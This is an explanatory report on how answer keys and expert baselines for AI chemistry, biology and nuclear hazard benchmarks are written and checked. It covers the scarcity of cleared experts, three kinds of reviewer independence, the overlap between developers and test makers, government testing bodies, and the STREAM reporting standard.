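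Other people know the answer but aren't allowed to see the question. A government grants a security clearance after a background investigation, and the holder may then read the classified material that the job requires. A company grants access less formally, perhaps through a confidentiality agreement, and only to its own material. Neither permission replaces the other, so a virologist whom a developer trusts still can't open a classified report. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory may know that a company's answer key is wrong but be forbidden to explain why, which leaves the company with an objection it can't evaluate.

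Some qualified people don't want the work. A professor who reviews secret items can't publish the results, and may not want to be associated with weapons or with AI companies. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because test owners seldom report how many experts turned them down.

Conflicts of interest rule out other experts. An expert may work for the developer whose model is being tested, or for a firm that sells evaluations to that developer. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. The test's owner can exclude everyone with such a tie, but in a narrow field this may exclude the people who know most.

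These causes need different remedies. Higher fees may persuade a reluctant professor to take part, but they won't increase the number of people who have done a rare experiment. A clearance gives a knowledgeable person access but doesn't remove a financial tie to the developer.

### Who counts as an expert

The size of the pool also depends on how "expert" is defined. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and human specialists on three computer-based biology tasks, including programming a laboratory robot. The paper states that there is "no consensus on who exactly constitutes an 'expert.'" Its human participants needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed a year of practical molecular biology experience and two years of Python programming experience.

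The programming requirement affected the result. Participants averaged 20% on the robot task, while two of the models got full marks in every run. Some of the participants' errors were in the biology and others were in the code. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally do the DNA-design task by hand or with a dedicated design tool instead of writing a program. A biologist who never programs might understand the task better than anyone in the sample but would not qualify to be in it.

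Other tests define an expert differently. The 19 scientists in OpenAI's baseline for short-answer ProtocolQA had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The three SecureBio staff members who questioned GPT-5.5 had a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience. All of these people count as experts in the published reports, although the most experienced have perhaps ten times as much laboratory experience as the least experienced.

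A baseline and an answer key need different kinds of expert. The baseline should represent the people whose skill the developer worries a model could match, so a virologist with one year's experience may belong in it. A validator has to be right about the particular item, and practical experience may matter more for that than a degree.

### The labour budget

Suppose yogurt-making is a state secret and ten microbiologists are cleared to discuss it. The owner of a 300-item test wants three one-hour reviews of each item. That takes 900 hours, or 90 hours for each microbiologist.

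Ninety hours is a little over two weeks of full-time work, but these experts have other jobs, and at half a day a week they would need more than five months. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days. The owner of an answer key can validate it in advance, but if they find a fault during the test, they have no time to send the item back to the experts for another review.

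Writing and baseline testing add to the reviewing time. If writing an item takes two hours and each of three baseline participants spends half an hour on it, the total rises to 1,950 hours, or almost five full-time weeks per expert.

The number of experts is a tighter limit than their hours. Each item needs one author, three reviewers and three baseline participants. Nobody can fill two of these roles for the same item, because the author knows the answer and the reviewers may have seen it. So every item uses seven of the ten microbiologists. If the reviewers find an ambiguity and the author rewrites the item, three new reviewers take the remaining three microbiologists, and nobody is left to settle a dispute. This assumes that all ten can answer every item. If only four know about starter cultures, an item on that subject can have an author and three reviewers but no baseline participants.

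The shortage of experts also makes the test harder to keep secret. Filling seven roles on each of 300 items takes 2,100 assignments, or 210 for each of the ten microbiologists, so each of them will have seen 70% of the test.

Suppose a rival developer builds its own test with the same procedure, and seven people work on a similar item about starter cultures for each test. With only ten experts to choose from, at least four must have worked on both items. If a model scores the same on the two tests, the second result adds less than it appears to, because a mistake that these four share could be in both keys.

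A shorter test of 150 items would allow six reviews of each item in the same 900 hours, but its score would be less precise. For a model that matches the key half the time, the choice of items alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points on 300 items and 8 points on 150. But if a tenth of the keys are wrong, a model whose true accuracy is 50% can lose five points, which the margin doesn't reflect. A test owner with few experts may therefore do better with a small, well-checked test than with a large one that has fewer reviews per item.

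However, six reviewers and an author would again use seven of the ten people, leaving only three for the baseline. The owner can pay the same people to work more hours but can't hire more people who haven't seen the item.

### Three meanings of independence

Test papers often describe a review as independent, and the word can mean at least three things.

Blind answering, in which validators don't see the key, protects them from being swayed by a persuasive but mistaken explanation. Organisational independence means that validators work for neither the author's employer nor the developer whose model is being tested, which protects against pressure and self-interest. Independence of sources means that they learned the subject from different teachers, manuals or experience, which protects against shared errors.

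A validator can have one kind of independence without the others. A colleague in the same lab may answer blind but have trained under the same supervisor as the author. A microbiologist at a rival dairy may have different experience but still approve a bad key after reading the author's explanation.

Few cleared experts remain if a reviewer must have a different employer from the item's author, no prior knowledge of the key, and different training. Suppose the author has written an item about yogurt and has nine cleared colleagues. Three work for the same dairy as the author, and two others helped edit the item and know its key. Of the remaining four, three trained in the author's old laboratory, so only one person is independent in all three ways.

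The owner must then decide which kind of independence to give up. For an item that depends on bench experience, requiring someone from a different employer would be a mistake if that left only people with the author's training.

 
Blind answering is the cheapest kind to keep, because it only requires the owner to hide the key until the validator has answered.

Published accounts of hazard tests cover these kinds of independence unevenly. Li and colleagues used reviewers from different organisations for WMDP but don't describe blind answers. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has blind answers to a third of its questions. Test papers hardly ever report where the validators learned their subject.

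### Who writes, checks and takes the tests

A few organisations fill most of the roles.

| Test | Who wrote the items | Who supplied the expert baseline | A developer that uses the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB | SecureBio and outside experts, some with the Center for AI Safety | SecureBio | OpenAI |
| Short-answer ProtocolQA | FutureHouse, then OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Tacit-knowledge test | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
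| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists working with OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Proxy-agent tests | Meta, Frontier Design Group and outside experts | None given | Meta |

In three of the five rows, OpenAI helped produce the test, supplied the baseline and then used the score to judge its own model. Meta built its two proxy tests with Frontier Design Group, and Meta's report gives expert scores for SecureBio's tests but not for these two.

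None of this suggests misconduct, since someone had to pay for the tests and the developers had the strongest reason to want them. But the overlap affects which errors people look for. Wrong keys usually make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is, so a company that hopes to release the model gains little by looking for them. OpenAI has sometimes chosen methods that make its models look more capable, such as counting refusals as successes, but an outside reviewer would not have to rely on the company's goodwill.

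The same specialists may also write tests for rival companies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) list the consultancy Deloitte as the maker of 33 private questions that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Deloitte had taken over Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024, so some of the people who wrote OpenAI's questions may have worked on Anthropic's too. Four of the VCT paper's nine authors had also worked on WMDP earlier, as had *ABC-Bench*'s lead author.

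SecureBio is separate from the developers and has published rules to stay that way. It accepts money from companies for some assessments and discloses it, but never makes payment depend on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings. It also keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares, since a model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them before.

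SecureBio also withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers and gives them only summary scores. This makes it harder to train a model towards the answers, but it also prevents a developer's own biologists from spotting errors in the answer key. SecureBio could recover some of that help by showing disputed items to a few company scientists who have no part in training models, though each additional reviewer would increase the risk of a leak.

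### How governments take part

Governments employ many of the people who already have clearance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

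CAISI can also call on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government. According to NIST, the taskforce's founding members included the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. CAISI therefore probably has better access to nuclear specialists than any company does. NIST says one of its teams also creates chemistry and biology benchmarks, and runs and interprets evaluations.

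The UK AI Security Institute tests developers' models too, and works with similar bodies abroad. UK AISI (2026) reports that their international network has completed its first best-practice guidance, which is for outside evaluators.

Little seems to be public about how any of these governments write or check an answer key. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one published product of government work (CAISSI is another abbreviation for the US centre). The product is DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

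The fullest public account of official experts checking labels is about a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Although the classifier is a filter rather than a question test, the labels on its test conversations serve as an answer key.

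The work went through several stages:

1. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's models in a secure environment.
2. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it, and Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones, each with an expected label.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels.
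5. Anthropic refined the classifier after the agency's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

Artificial prompts solved a problem for both sides, since the agency could not release classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since its only errors were missed concerning prompts, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning (0.052 × 0.73 ≈ 0.038). With 300 prompts, roughly 80 would have been harmless. Zero false alarms among 80 prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. In real use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

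Anthropic does not report how many NNSA experts checked the labels, whether they labelled any prompts blind or how often they disagreed. The test was also not independent of the classifier, because the agency's list shaped the classifier, its examples shaped the test, and its staff judged the outcome. If the list left out a warning sign, the test prompts could easily have left it out too. There may have been no alternative, because few people outside the agency have the necessary knowledge. Still, the 96.2% measures only how well the classifier reproduced the agency's view, not whether that view was complete.

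Access to official experts can also depend on politics. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Salem pointed out that this could affect the nuclear work (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A company that relies on one agency to validate its labels could lose all its validators at once.

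Outsiders can also see less of official testing than before. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays accounts that the administration told the government's evaluators to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Later in the year, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Readers can't tell whether government experts check their answer keys carefully.

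### Making a small pool go further

Splitting an item into harmless parts can save cleared experts' time. Suppose cheese stands in for the secret subject, and an item asks why a batch of mozzarella won't stretch. One dairy scientist could confirm how acidic the curd must be, and another how quickly a certain starter makes it that acidic. Neither needs to see the whole question. A cleared expert then checks only that the parts together support the recorded answer. If this takes 20 minutes instead of an hour, the review time falls from 900 hours to 300.

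The method suits items built from separate facts. It is less suitable for troubleshooting. If the question is why a cheese spoiled, for example, every part of the answer may be true and the conclusion still wrong because something else spoiled it. The owner also has to send the parts to different people, or a reviewer may work out the original question.

Stand-in questions save more of cleared experts' time. Meta's 400 questions on laboratory protocols use 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. Three one-hour reviews of every question would take 1,200 hours, but biologists without clearance can do them. Cleared experts need only judge how closely each organism resembles its dangerous counterpart, which would take 360 hours even if three experts each spent an eight-hour day per organism. However, one wrong judgment could make all of the roughly 27 questions about an organism misleading,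 even though their answer keys are correct.

Paying more people works well where the knowledge is fairly common. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per finished task and collected 175 hours of expert work. The 34 submissions they analysed would have cost about $6,800, or $39 an hour. At that rate, 900 hours of review would cost about $35,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Lack of money therefore can't be the main reason for the shortage of validators for the most sensitive items, unless cleared experts charge vastly more.

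Their payment rule also gave participants no reason to guess what an author believed, because they had to make a reasonable effort but their pay didn't depend on giving the recorded answer. To make sure that the answers were the participants' own, Liu and colleagues used screenshots from the freelancing site Upwork and compared submissions with AI-written ones. Without such checks, an owner might pay several experts for blind answers and receive the same model's answer several times.

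Developers could share a standing pool of cleared experts. With 30 people instead of ten, 900 hours of work would come to 30 hours each, and an item that used seven experts would leave 23 who had not worked on it. But every developer's key would then depend on the same group. A shared pool makes sense if its members come from different laboratories and the owners rotate them, so that no small set of people validates every test on a subject.

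### What STREAM requires developers to disclose

If only a few people can check an answer key, the developer can at least publish how they checked it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for this purpose in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria for what a developer should publish about a chemistry or biology benchmark, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. They revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

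One criterion deals directly with the answer key: to earn half a point, the developer must describe how the key or rubric was created. If the test is public and unaltered, naming it and its designers' institution is enough. For any other test, the developer must give the qualifications and affiliations of the people who wrote the key. If the developer created the test with an outside firm, it must also state its own role. These details would clarify several rows of the table above.

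For the full point, the developer must also state whether anyone, such as a separate group of experts, checked the key, and briefly describe the check. If any items were ambiguous, the developer must explain in the report how it handled them, for example whether it dropped items when reviewers could not agree on one answer.

McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of good reporting, in which two microbiologists with PhDs write a rubric and a research team refines it while reading graded responses. Two more microbiologists then check the questions and rubrics independently, and the team discards five questions on which they disagree.

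The example is far more informative than most model reports, but it does not show whether the second pair answered before seeing the rubric, or whether all four came from one laboratory. Refining a rubric while reading models' responses could also bias it towards what models tend to write.

Other STREAM criteria cover graders and expert baselines. If humans grade free answers, the developer should report their qualifications, number and recruitment, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If a model does the grading, the developer should report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human graders. For an expert baseline, the developer should report the participants' fields and experience and disclose likely sources of bias, such as drawing them all from one research group. This disclosure of bias is the closest STREAM comes to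 addressing independence of sources, but it applies to the people who take the test, not to those who validate the key.

McCaslin and colleagues state that the STREAM standard covers the quality of reporting, and that a report can comply even if the evaluation is badly flawed. A high STREAM score is therefore not a sign of a good answer key. A developer could apparently earn full credit by describing who wrote the key and admitting that nobody checked it. That admission would still let readers give the evaluation's results less weight.

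### Evidence of compliance

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences. They also invited the companies to object. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results show what the developers disclosed unprompted, not whether they follow STREAM now.

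For 16 of the 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues found at least one report that complied fully or in part, but no single evaluation came close to meeting all 16. Anthropic's best evaluation met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for its short-answer version of ProtocolQA, which is based on a public test, but only 8 of 22 for the private long-form questions it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. These totals cover all reporting details, not only those about the answer key, but of these two OpenAI tests, the one outsiders could not inspect was less thoroughly documented.

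None of the three reports included an example question, even a redacted one. Secrecy is a weak excuse for this, because the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, had already advised developers in March 2025 to publish one question from each benchmark with hazardous details removed (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers*, 2025).

Reporting may have improved since, but gaps remain. Meta's 2026 description of its BioKnowledge Proxy test names Frontier Design Group and explains how specialists chose the topics. It refers to the other contributors only as "a set of external experts", doesn't give their qualifications, and mentions no separate check of the answer key. Meta could have described the experts' qualifications and said whether the key was checked in a few more sentences, without revealing any questions.

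### Vouching for secret details

When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets a developer leave them out of its report without losing credit. The developer must give the information to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety or security institute, confirm in the report that it has done so, and include a statement from the third party about what it saw.

The value of such a statement depends on what the third party did. An official who reads a description of the review process can confirm that the process exists, but the institute would have to test the key to learn whether it is right. It could choose 50 items at random and have two cleared experts answer each one blind, which would take about 100 hours. The public statement could then give the number of matches, the number of disputes and how many disputes the experts settled against the key, without describing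 any item.

The institute would need experts who had no part in the test. The Frontier Model Forum lists several uses of outside assessment, including confirming a developer's claims and supplementing the developer's expertise. Different people could do each if the pool were large, but in a pool of ten, the specialist who helped write an item may be the only one available to confirm it. The statement should therefore disclose any such overlap. The statement also has to reach the public, which may be difficult in the United States if the government's evaluators can no longer publish their findings about a model.
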